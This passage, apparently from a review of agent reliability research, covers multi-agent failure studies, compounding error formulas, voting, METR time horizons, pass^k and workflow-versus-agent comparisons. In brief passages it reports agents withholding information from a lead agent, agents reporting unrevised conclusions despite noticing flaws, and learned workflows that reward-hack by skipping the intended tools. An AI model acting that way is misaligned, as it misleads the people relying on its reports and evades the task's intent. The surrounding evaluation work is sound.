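| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% |

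Across all tasks and team designs, the average effect was close to zero. The effect varied widely, depending mainly on whether the work divides into independent parts. In financial analysis, one worker can read news about regulation while another reads a company's official filings and a third assesses its operations. A single agent has to do all this in turn and runs out of steps before it has covered enough of the material.

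In the Minecraft tasks, by contrast, a single agent can craft a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. When a lead agent divided this task among three workers, it assigned one to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see. Only the third worker did anything necessary, and the messages between the agents used up the budget.

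Kim and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. Their own results follow it only loosely. On the office tasks, a single agent scored 62.9%, but a team of equals did slightly better, at 66.4%. On the command-line tasks, a single agent scored well below the threshold, but a team with a lead did even worse. The full statistical model, which also includes factors such as the number of tools, correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the configurations it had not seen. It explains only a little over a third of the variation in scores, so it is better at ranking designs than at predicting their scores.

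In the study, agents that work separately "amplify" errors 17.2 times and teams with a lead 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures add to the record of a run. The share of tasks that fail rises much less, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3.

The equal budget makes the comparison fair, but companies often spend more on teams to finish sooner. Kim and colleagues estimate that a team with a lead needs almost four times as many tokens as a single agent to perform equally well. That may be worth the extra tokens for the financial tasks. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones will exceed the 45% threshold on more tasks. By the study's reasoning, teams will then be less useful for today's work, and their advantage will move to harder problems.

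#### How teams fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) examines how such teams fail. Experts closely studied records of 150 runs and derived 14 types of failure. The researchers then applied these types to 1,642 records from seven popular frameworks for building teams of agents.

| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | An agent ignores a requirement, repeats a finished step or does not recognise when to stop |
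| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | An agent withholds information, ignores a message or guesses instead of asking |
| Task verification | 23.5% | The run ends too early, nobody checks the result, or the check is wrong |

Many later papers quote a different split of 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%, which covers only 210 of the records.

In one run, an agent operating a phone app learned from the documentation that the username had to be a phone number. It did not tell the agent directing it, and the login failed. This kind of failure occurs only in teams, and it can happen even when each agent is capable on its own. Other failures on the list, such as repeating a step, also affect single agents, so the shares do not show how much trouble a developer would avoid by using one agent. They also describe only the mix of failures, not how often teams fail.

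More discussion is not a reliable remedy. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that made forecasts together. In one case, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another, agents working in sequence settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies such breakdowns more finely, which could help software detect them early. But it studied only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so some of its warning signs may be just as common in successful ones.

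### Checks around a team of agents

A recent system for analysing X-ray data combines all three mixtures. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (Zhou, 2026) describes a team in which two workers, running on models from different companies, analyse the same data and debate the results. A lead settles their disagreements. When the team lacks a tool, the lead has a coding agent write one, and the system keeps it for later analyses.

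Keeping such tools is risky, because a faulty one will spoil every analysis that uses it. Zhou cites a benchmark in which 215 of 222 tools written by an agent gave wrong results on every new input. Each new tool therefore has to pass automatic tests and then a review by a model from another company, before a person decides whether to trust it permanently. Zhou planted 65 defects to test these checks. The automatic tests missed 47, and the reviewing model caught 46 of those. But it also rejected 40 of 69 correct changes, which creates a lot of unnecessary rework.

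Code also controls what the agents may report. A number can enter a report only if it appears in an approved tool's recorded output or in the original request, or if the agent states where in a published paper it found it. This rule blocks invented results, which instructions alone often fail to prevent. In 82.5% of analyses in another study that Zhou cites, agents noticed a flaw in their own work but reported the unrevised conclusion anyway.

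When Zhou asked the team to reproduce published measurements of the black hole system Cygnus X-1, all 14 values agreed with the originals within three standard errors. The work took seven hours and cost $55. However, all ten values for polarisation strength were lower than the published ones. The team reported this pattern but did not find the cause. A related project traced it to the way the analysis weighted the data. The rule had guaranteed that each number came from an approved tool, but not that the tool used the best method. With weaker models in the main roles, the team recovered 12 of the 14 values and reported the other two as not measured.

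## How errors accumulate and how reliability is measured

A system that rarely makes a mistake can still fail most of its long jobs. Suppose a run has *n* steps, each of which succeeds with probability *p*. Suppose also that the steps fail independently of one another, and that a single mistake ruins the run because nothing later repairs it. Two steps then both succeed with probability p × p, three with p × p × p, and the whole run with

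P(success) = pⁿ.

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a run of 100 steps succeeds only about 37% of the time. *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) applies the same rule to scripted pipelines whose steps differ in reliability, multiplying the success probabilities of the individual steps.

Taking logarithms gives the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen level *s*, which is ln(s) / ln(p).

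| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 | 7 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks minor on a test of single steps, but it lets the system complete runs ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) argues that tests made up of short tasks therefore understate progress.

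The formula pⁿ is easy to misapply because it applies in full only where later steps depend on earlier ones. The shop's agent needed five model calls to refund a broken vase, so at 99% per call it would get a claim right about 95% of the time. The backlog of 400 claims would take 2,000 calls, for which pⁿ gives the chance of a night without any mistakes, about two in a billion. But a mistake on one claim does not affect the next, so on average the agent would settle about 380 claims correctly and 20 wrongly.

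It also assumes that mistakes are never corrected. Yang and Zhu's formula for two agents working in a loop requires both to be right in every round. If each is right 95% of the time, one round succeeds 90% of the time and three rounds succeed 74% of the time, so under this formula another round of review can only lower the success rate. In practice, developers add rounds because a later one can correct an earlier mistake.

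### Retries, checkers and votes

A script can repeat a failed step only if something detects the failure. Suppose a checker accepts correct work with probability *b* and wrong work with probability *a*. Of all attempts, a share pb is correct and passes, and a share (1 − p)a is wrong and passes anyway. The probability that accepted work is correct is therefore

pb / (pb + (1 − p)a).

With p = 0.9, b = 0.95 and a = 0.2, this is 0.855 / 0.875, or about 97.7%. The checker rejects one attempt in eight, and more than a third of the rejected attempts are correct. If the script retries until an attempt passes, it needs 1.14 attempts per step on average, and its chance of completing all ten steps correctly rises from 35% to 79%.

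The checker's two error rates have different effects. Cutting *a* from 0.2 to 0.02 raises the reliability of accepted work to 99.8%. With *a* still at 0.2, raising *b* from 0.95 to 1 hardly changes reliability (97.8%) but saves retries. If *a* and *b* are equal, the formula gives *p* again, so the checks add work without improving reliability. By the same formula, a little over 60% of the results that passed Zhang, Xu and Chen's customer-service checker were correct, compared with 43% before the check. This is a real improvement, but reliability is still far too low for a shop to pay refunds without reviewing them.

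All this assumes that each retry is a fresh attempt with the same chance of success. If the customer's message does not identify the broken item, that information is missing from every retry. More retries then only raise the chance that a wrong answer gets past the checker.

Voting needs no checker. If three calls are each right with probability 0.9 and make independent mistakes, the majority is right with probability

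p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972.

But calls to the same model tend to fail on the same inputs. Suppose the model always gets 8% of inputs wrong and makes occasional random mistakes on the others, so that a single call is right 90% of the time. A majority vote over three calls is then right only 91.9% of the time. If the three calls always make the same mistakes, voting doesn't improve accuracy at all.

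Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite recent experiments in which agents running on the same model often failed together, and conclude that multiplying the reliabilities of separate components gives a misleading estimate of the system's reliability. The estimate is too high when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes, because both can fail on the same case. It is too low for a chain in which every step has to succeed, because failures that cluster on a few hard cases leave more of the other cases free of failures.

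### Feedback and the influence of earlier mistakes

An agent can do better than pⁿ when its environment reveals a mistake in time. If the agent notices and repairs a share *r* of its mistakes, the effective success rate per step is

p′ = p + (1 − p)r.

In the SWE-agent experiments, the agent recovered from about 57% of the edits the harness rejected. If it recovered from every kind of mistake at that rate, a step that succeeds 99% of the time would effectively succeed 99.6% of the time, and a run of 100 steps would succeed 65% of the time instead of 37%. A script can also retry after an error, but its author has to anticipate what a useful second attempt would be.

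Many mistakes produce no error message. If the payment tool accepts a wrong refund, *r* is zero. Noticing the mistake later may not help, because the money is already gone.

Asking a model to check itself is a weak substitute for feedback. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their previous answer before each new step. Google's Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the extra text soon filled their context windows and their accuracy collapsed. Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

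The same experiments showed how an agent can do worse than pⁿ. They measured how well models carry out a long task when given the plan and all the facts. Each model received a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model was given one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models did this almost perfectly on the first turn. But by the fifteenth turn, even the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

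Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an earlier error did not by itself make later turns count as wrong. A longer context might make any task harder, or the model might be imitating its own mistakes. To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented histories that contained a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start, so length alone had some effect. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

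Larger models stayed accurate over more turns, but their size did not protect them from the effect of earlier errors. Very large models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was free of mistakes, but still got worse when it contained them. A likely reason is that language models learn to continue a text in keeping with what came before, so a history full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

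Models trained to reason before answering were largely unaffected by earlier errors. Qwen3's reasoning versions stayed equally accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewards success at the task, or because their written reasoning did not refer back to earlier totals, but the study could not establish which mattered. For models without such training, removing old turns from the context helped considerably. That works for a running total, where only the latest value matters, but an agent helping a customer may need information from an earlier message.

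This simple form of self-conditioning is probably less of a problem than it was in 2025, because the leading models now reason before they act. Something similar may still happen in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent tests and judged that in 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test, the agent built on or repeated its own mistakes. They say this judgement is subjective, and an agent may also repeat a mistake because the task is too hard for it.

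### A million steps without an error

A script can prevent self-conditioning by giving each model call only the current state of the task. *LEAD*, a 2026 paper on long reasoning tasks, uses the term atomic decomposition for this method, in which the model receives that state and produces one move and the next state. The paper tests it on puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

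In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took this approach to its extreme with a 20-disk puzzle that needs at least 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. At the time, leading reasoning models that tried to write out all the moves themselves succeeded with five or six disks and almost always failed with more. Meyerson and colleagues instead called GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, separately for every move. Each prompt contained the rules, a strategy that solves the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks.

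They also voted on every move. The script kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If only one wrong answer competes with the right one, and *k* is the required lead, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If each call has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the chance of a million correct moves without voting is practically zero. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises that chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks would need only slightly more voting. The system completed the whole puzzle without an error.

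The voting depends on mistakes being independent, so the researchers discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens instead of trying to repair it. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten. Such answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding them made it less common for the first two votes on a move to both be wrong. A few moves were still unusually difficult for the model, for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

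Few jobs have the properties that made this possible. The puzzle had a known strategy, and a short ordinary program could have solved it without a model. The positions of the 20 disks contain everything the next call needs, whereas facts were lost when Bu, Peng and colleagues split mathematics problems into steps. Each step of the puzzle was also small enough for the right answer to be the most common one, and right answers matched exactly, so code could count them. The shop could use voting to decide whether a message is about damage or lateness, but could not easily use it to choose the wording of a reply, because two good replies rarely match, though Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could judge whether two answers are equivalent.

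The researchers distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one, and their experiment tested only the first. In early trials, they also had models vote on how to divide a task, with promising results on multiplying large numbers. But a customer's case can change halfway through, and an agent has to work out its steps as it goes. A wrong move in the peg puzzle also has no effect until the script accepts it, whereas three votes for a mistaken refund would still send the money.

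### Half-lives and time horizons

Most real jobs have no natural unit like a disk move, so their steps are hard to count. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time instead. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it proposed tracking progress by the length of tasks that models can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, in expert human working time, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. A one-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take an expert an hour, though the agent may need only minutes.

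Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that a very simple model fits METR's original results about as well as the curve METR had used. In this model an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

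S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

This has the same form as pⁿ, but with task length measured in minutes instead of steps. The horizon is therefore a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so a 50% chance falls to 25%.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Under Ord's model, it should complete a two-hour task 24% of the time. Its 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, or 19 minutes; METR's estimate was 15 minutes. For 99% success, the predicted horizon is only 51 seconds. An agent with a long 50% horizon can therefore have a very short horizon at the reliability a business would want.

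Ord suggested that the pattern may arise because long tasks consist of many subtasks that all have to succeed, and agents rarely recover from a failure. He presented this explanation as suggestive, and noted that people did not follow the same curve. They succeeded at about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, which on that curve implies 6% at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20%. People may be better at correcting their mistakes, or the average may combine skilled people with less skilled ones.

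Combining easy and hard tasks can produce the same effect in the results of a single agent. Imagine that half the tasks of every length have a half-life of four hours and the other half 30 minutes. The agent completes 55% of one-hour tasks. Squaring this gives 30% for two-hour tasks, but the agent completes 38% of them, because most of its successes come from the easier kind. The agent seems to fail less often as a task goes on, even though its chance of failure is constant within each task.

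Later analyses fitted more flexible curves, and Ord himself concluded in 2026 that the failure rate probably declines during a task. However, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a horizon curve of the usual shape cannot rule out a failure rate that rises within every task, no matter how many tasks METR adds.

Repeated runs of the same task can help test whether the failure rate is constant. If it is, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed exactly as often as one run of a two-hour task. In METR's older data, the five leading models succeeded on both runs of a task more often than on one run of a task twice as long. A natural explanation is that mistakes accumulate, making the second hour of a task riskier than the first, but the same pattern could also arise if human working time is only a loose measure of a task's difficulty. In METR's newer data, the result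 depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao concludes that settling the question would take experiments on the same task at several lengths.

The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Ord's simple curve does not include this range of nearly constant difficulty.

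METR's original tasks were also narrow. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) points out that they all involved software engineering or research, and that software could score the results automatically. None involved other agents. A shop cannot use a time horizon from these tasks to judge how long its agent can deal with an angry customer.

Horizons have still grown quickly. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, and reported that its tests contained few tasks that the latest models could not do. The next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working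 week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months.

If an agent's 50% horizon is 40 hours, Ord's model puts its 80% horizon at about 13 hours and its 99% horizon at about 35 minutes. These figures are rough, given the doubts about the curve, but they show how much the horizon depends on the required success rate. Performance also depends on the type of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that its staff found none of them useful.

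### All runs or just one: pass^k

A company that handles the same kind of request every day needs to know whether an agent that succeeded once will succeed again. τ-bench ("tau-bench"), a 2024 test in which agents serve simulated customers, introduced pass^k to measure this. It is the probability that *k* runs of the same task all succeed. The similarly named pass@k is the probability that at least one of them does. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep one that works, while pass^k suits customer service, where each customer gets only one run and the next customer with the same problem should get the same result.

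To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task *n* times and counts the successes, *c*. The estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. With six successes in eight runs, there are 70 ways to choose four runs, and 15 of them contain only successes. Pass^4 is therefore 15/70, or about 0.21. Simply raising the observed success rate of 75% to the fourth power would give 0.32, but that method overestimates pass^k on average when there are few runs. The tester then averages the estimates over all tasks.

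Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^k. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time on every task has a pass^4 of 0.32, while one that always succeeds on three quarters of the tasks and always fails on the rest has a pass^4 of 0.75. The shop would be better off with the second agent, since it could learn which requests the agent fails and send those to staff.

METR's software tasks look more like the second case. Zhao cites an analysis in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. In another analysis of the same data, requiring four successes out of four shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3 or 2.4. With a constant failure rate, the factor would have been four.

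### Twelve measures of reliability

Repeating identical runs leaves much of an agent's reliability unmeasured. An agent may reach the same outcome every time until a customer phrases the request differently, or it may fail rarely but disastrously. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve metrics based on ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can be deadly.

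| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and need similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness (3) | How much accuracy remains after tool failures, changes to data formats, and rewordings of the request |
| Predictability (3) | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines both |
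| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The study first appeared in February 2026. The later conference version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It also corrects an earlier version's calculation of outcome consistency. The agents worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves searching the web and handling files, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The study left out the other 24 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, using settings meant to keep random variation low. They also tried five rewordings of each request, made tools fail 20% of the time and changed the format of the data that the tools returned. After each task, the agent rated its own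 confidence.

Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much faster. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents often failed at tasks they had solved in another run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which would make it harder for an auditor to compare two cases. A workflow with a fixed sequence avoids this problem. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to solve a task.

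Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. Their stated confidence came closer to their actual success rate, especially in Claude models. But on GAIA, the newest models were no better than earlier ones at reporting higher confidence when they succeeded than when they failed, and some were worse, so a shop could not rely on an agent's confidence to decide which cases staff should see. Recent models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

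The slow progress partly reflects how the study defines consistency. If an agent succeeds in a share p̂ of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency is (2p̂ − 1)². An agent scores a perfect 1 if it succeeds in all five runs or fails all five. Four successes score 0.36 and three score only 0.04, so an agent that improves from no successes to three becomes much less consistent by this measure, though most users would prefer the improved agent. This strictness, along with the different tasks, may help explain why Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency while most of METR's repeated runs agreed.

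The researchers acknowledge other limits of the study. They tested only one harness on each benchmark and used a language model to judge safety violations. They deliberately left safety out of the overall score because an average could hide rare but catastrophic actions. The results also do not cover models released since the study, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

A company therefore has to measure its own system, and rare failures take many runs to find. If the shop's agent handles 300 test claims without an error, its true failure rate could still be 1%, because an agent with that failure rate has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing the whole test. The result also applies only to the system the shop tested. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts whenever a company changes a prompt, model or tool.

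## Workflows and agents compared on the same tasks

The most direct way to choose between a workflow and an agent is to build both with the same model and tools and give them the same tasks. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compares the two this way on 19 standard tests, including date puzzles, medical scores, tax returns and customer service.

Over about six weeks, the researchers wrote a set of tools for each test. Some were ordinary Python functions. Others, which they call pseudo-tools, were calls to a model that received only the information needed for one step. In the workflow, Python code called the tools in an order a researcher had chosen. The agent had the same tools in a ReAct loop and chose the order itself. A third version answered in a single model call without tools. All three ran on DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model from 2025.

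| Test | Workflow | Agent | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA (calculations from financial reports) | 75%, $0.12 | 32%, $0.95 | 62%, $0.14 |
| RuleArena Tax (US income tax) | 50%, $1.01 | 15%, $3.49 | 11%, $0.68 |
| Date understanding (working out a date from a description) | 84%, $0.28 | 93%, $0.99 | 52%, $0.10 |
| τ-bench retail (customer service) | 52%, $4.75 | 56%, $7.03 | 11%, $3.50 |
| Average of all 19 tests | 64%, $0.70 | 56%, $1.66 | 47%, $0.44 |

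The percentages are the share of tasks each version got right, and the prices are for 100 tasks. The workflow scored higher than the agent on 12 of the 19 tests and cost less on every one.

The agent's two largest losses, on FinQA and the tax test, probably had little to do with planning. On FinQA, it scored 30 points lower than the same model with no tools. The tax toolkit contained only one function and one pseudo-tool, so the agent had almost no choice about the order in which to use them. Kumar and colleagues report that the agent's tool calls often failed because of syntax or content errors, which may explain both results.

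The agent won by nine points on the date puzzles, where different questions probably need different steps. Its four-point lead in retail customer service is less meaningful, because it amounts to about two conversations out of 54. On questions about a small table of penguins, a single model call scored 93%, the agent 72% and the workflow 63%. Both designs made this easy task harder by splitting it up, as also happened when Bu and colleagues divided mathematics problems into chains.

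### How much of the lead comes from tuning

Besides their fixed order, the workflows had the advantage of containing a person's knowledge of how to solve the problem, which the agent had to work out for itself. Each researcher spent weeks adjusting the workflows for one to three tests, while the agent in the main comparison received a default prompt that software generated from a short task description.

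Kumar and colleagues also tuned the prompts for single calls by hand, which raised their average from 47% to 56%. That equals the agent's score at little more than a quarter of its cost. About six points of the gain came from describing a procedure to follow, since the average was 50% without such instructions. If a written procedure helped the agent as much, most of the eight-point gap between agent and workflow would disappear, but the researchers did not test this. The tuned single calls solved none of the tasks that involve a hospital's record system, because better prompts could not replace the tools needed to act in it.

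In structural engineering, task knowledge made a much larger difference. *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on requests such as analysing a steel frame, which require a computable model of the structure, a calculation and a report. Agents with only general instructions produced a structural model in 87% of runs, but it matched the reference in only 25%, and 22% of runs succeeded completely. When the agents could also use written guidance for particular kinds of structure, complete success rose to 82.9%. That version also had stricter checks, so the guidance may not explain the whole increase.

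Qin and colleagues then replaced their specialised harness with a general-purpose agent loop that had the same engineering tools. With GLM-5.2, the general loop succeeded in 96.7% of runs and the specialised harness in 97.3%. The general loop took almost twice as long (382 seconds per task, compared with 196). Both systems were agents, so the comparison does not test a scripted workflow, but it suggests that task knowledge can matter more for accuracy than the software that runs the loop.

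The cost difference in the tests by Kumar and colleagues is easier to generalise than the accuracy difference. An agent's extra calls and growing log add to its cost with any model, but the accuracy difference may depend on the model used. DeepSeek-V3.1 is weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which have had much more training in using tools.

### Workflows that a model writes

A model can also write the workflow, which removes most of the hand-tuning. On eight of the tests, Kumar and colleagues had a strong coding model propose workflows, run them on examples with known answers and use the failures to write better ones. The hand-written workflows averaged 55% on these tests, while the model-written ones averaged between 62% and 76%, depending on the method. The figures for the method that revised workflows over several rounds are probably too high, because the researchers reported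 the best round's score on the same examples they had used to pick that round.

On three of the tests, the learning software wrote Python programs that did not use the model at all. These programs, sometimes hundreds of steps long, extracted facts from the question with text patterns and searched for a solution. On planning trips between cities, the hand-written workflow got 21% right, while one of these programs got 100% right at no model cost. Kumar and colleagues call this "reward hacking" because the programs did not use the tools they were supposed to combine.

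Most of these programs also worked on new questions from the same test. A travel agency might find one adequate if its customers write their requests in the test's fixed format. Otherwise the text patterns are likely to fail, as they did on the scanned invoices in Trooskens and colleagues' experiments. A developer therefore has to read a learned workflow before using it, even if it has a perfect score.

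The learned workflows also helped on three reasoning tests where the researchers saw no such shortcuts. These involve identifying a murderer, tracking objects and assigning people to teams. One method raised the average score from 62% to 73% at about the same running cost.

Models wrote tools for the agent as well. On a test about basketball contract rules, an agent with these learned tools got 72% right at $68.40 per 100 tasks, while a learned workflow with learned tools got 74% right at $1.44 per 100 tasks. No person tuned either version, so this comparison is stronger evidence than the main one that the agent's loop itself can be expensive.

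### Software repairs, where the result reversed

A scripted workflow also beat agents at fixing software bugs. The SWE-agent experiments had just shown that GPT-4 Turbo fixed far more bugs in a loop than in a single attempt. *Agentless* (2024) tested whether the loop was necessary by running a three-stage pipeline on the same 300 bugs.

In the first stage, the model narrows the bug's location from files to classes and functions, and then to particular lines. It does the last step four times, which gives four sets of possible locations. In the second stage, it writes ten patches for each set, or 40 in all. In the third, the model writes tests that should fail before the repair and pass after it. Code runs these tests and the project's existing ones, discards the worse patches, and takes a majority vote among the rest.

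With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 32% of the bugs at $0.70 each, while SWE-agent solved 18.3% at $2.53 each. A few commercial systems scored higher, up to 43%, but their makers disclosed little about how the systems worked. OpenAI used Agentless to present the coding results of GPT-4o and its next model, o1.

The pipeline produced a test that reproduced the bug in 213 of the 300 cases, but only 94 of those tests showed that the bug was gone when the researchers applied the developers' real repair. If no patch passes the new test, the pipeline falls back on the existing tests, so a bad test does not always ruin the result.

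Newer models soon changed the ranking. *Beyond Outcomes* (2026) lists scores for Agentless and two agents with successive versions of the same Claude model.

| Model | Agentless (workflow) | SWE-agent | OpenHands (agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 42.4% | 24.8% | 39.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44.6% | 45.8% | 52.2% |

The newer model raised the score of the Agentless workflow by 2 points and that of SWE-agent by 21. One likely reason is that a fixed pipeline cannot use a model's improved ability to explore a program and react to test results. According to *Kimi-Dev* (2025), which describes a model trained for software repairs, fixed pipelines work poorly when a repair takes several rounds of changes. Some other models did improve Agentless's score, which reached 49% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

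Even very simple agents have since far exceeded those scores. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, collected results on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An agent with a harness of roughly 100 lines of code solved 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5 and 82.6% with GPT-5.5. The survey has no Agentless scores for the last two models, and its sources used different settings, so these results don't show whether a modern pipeline would lag behind, or by how much.

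Model developers still found uses for the pipeline. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used a simplified version to focus training and testing on writing the repair. *Kimi-Dev* found that training a model on the pipeline's separate steps made its later training as an agent more stable and efficient.

Fixed rules can also help a current agent. *XFlow* (2026) added an enforced procedure to a simple agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to make sure the agent followed basic practices such as running relevant tests. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 77.4% to 79.8%, or 12 more tasks out of 500. The gain could partly be chance, but it is consistent with the idea that code can enforce good practices without choosing every step.

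### Other comparisons from 2026

The result of a comparison depends heavily on how well the workflow is designed. *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of following a fixed procedure in simulated conversations. In the scripted version, code tracked the current step and gave the model only that step's instructions. At each branching point, a separate model call chose the next step. In the other version, the model received the whole procedure and determined which step it was on. Both versions used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had 200 conversations for each procedure.

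| Procedure | Failed with the script | Failed when the model managed the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Booking travel | 24% | 11.5% |
| Technical support for Zoom | 9% | 0.5% |
| Insurance claims | 17% | 5% |

The scripted version made more model calls, but the other version cost 1.3 to 1.4 times as much per conversation because each of its calls included the full procedure. For insurance claims, the difference was about five cents.

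One Claude model played the customers and another judged the conversations, though GPT-4.1 as a second judge broadly confirmed the result. One published example is unconvincing because Dennis and colleagues blame the script for treating a travel budget of €2,600 as the total for four friends, when the simulated customer had not said that it was per person. The script's main handicap was that the model could not see later steps of the procedure. A developer could show it the whole procedure at every step while code still controlled the order, but the study did not test this. The systems had no tools, so the study could not measure whether they would have issued a wrong refund.

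An agent also did better than fixed workflows at searching for facts. *Utility-Guided Orchestration for Cost-Efficient Tool-Augmented LLM Services* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 200 HotpotQA questions, which require information from several Wikipedia pages, and scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much its words overlapped with the correct answer. The agent averaged 0.27. The best fixed workflow, which always searched twice, averaged 0.17 and used nearly as many tokens. Adding a fixed verification step to a workflow lowered its score to 0.06. Some questions need a second search and others do not, but a fixed workflow cannot adjust the number of searches to the question. All the scores were low, so a better model or search tool might change the ranking.

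#### A comparison with late-2026 models

*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on translating physics software from Fortran, an old programming language, to C++. In one design, a script assigned files to several agents working in parallel, and another agent combined and tested the results. In the other, one agent wrote the code and a second reviewed it, for up to five rounds. Both designs put agents inside a script, but the first has much more structure.

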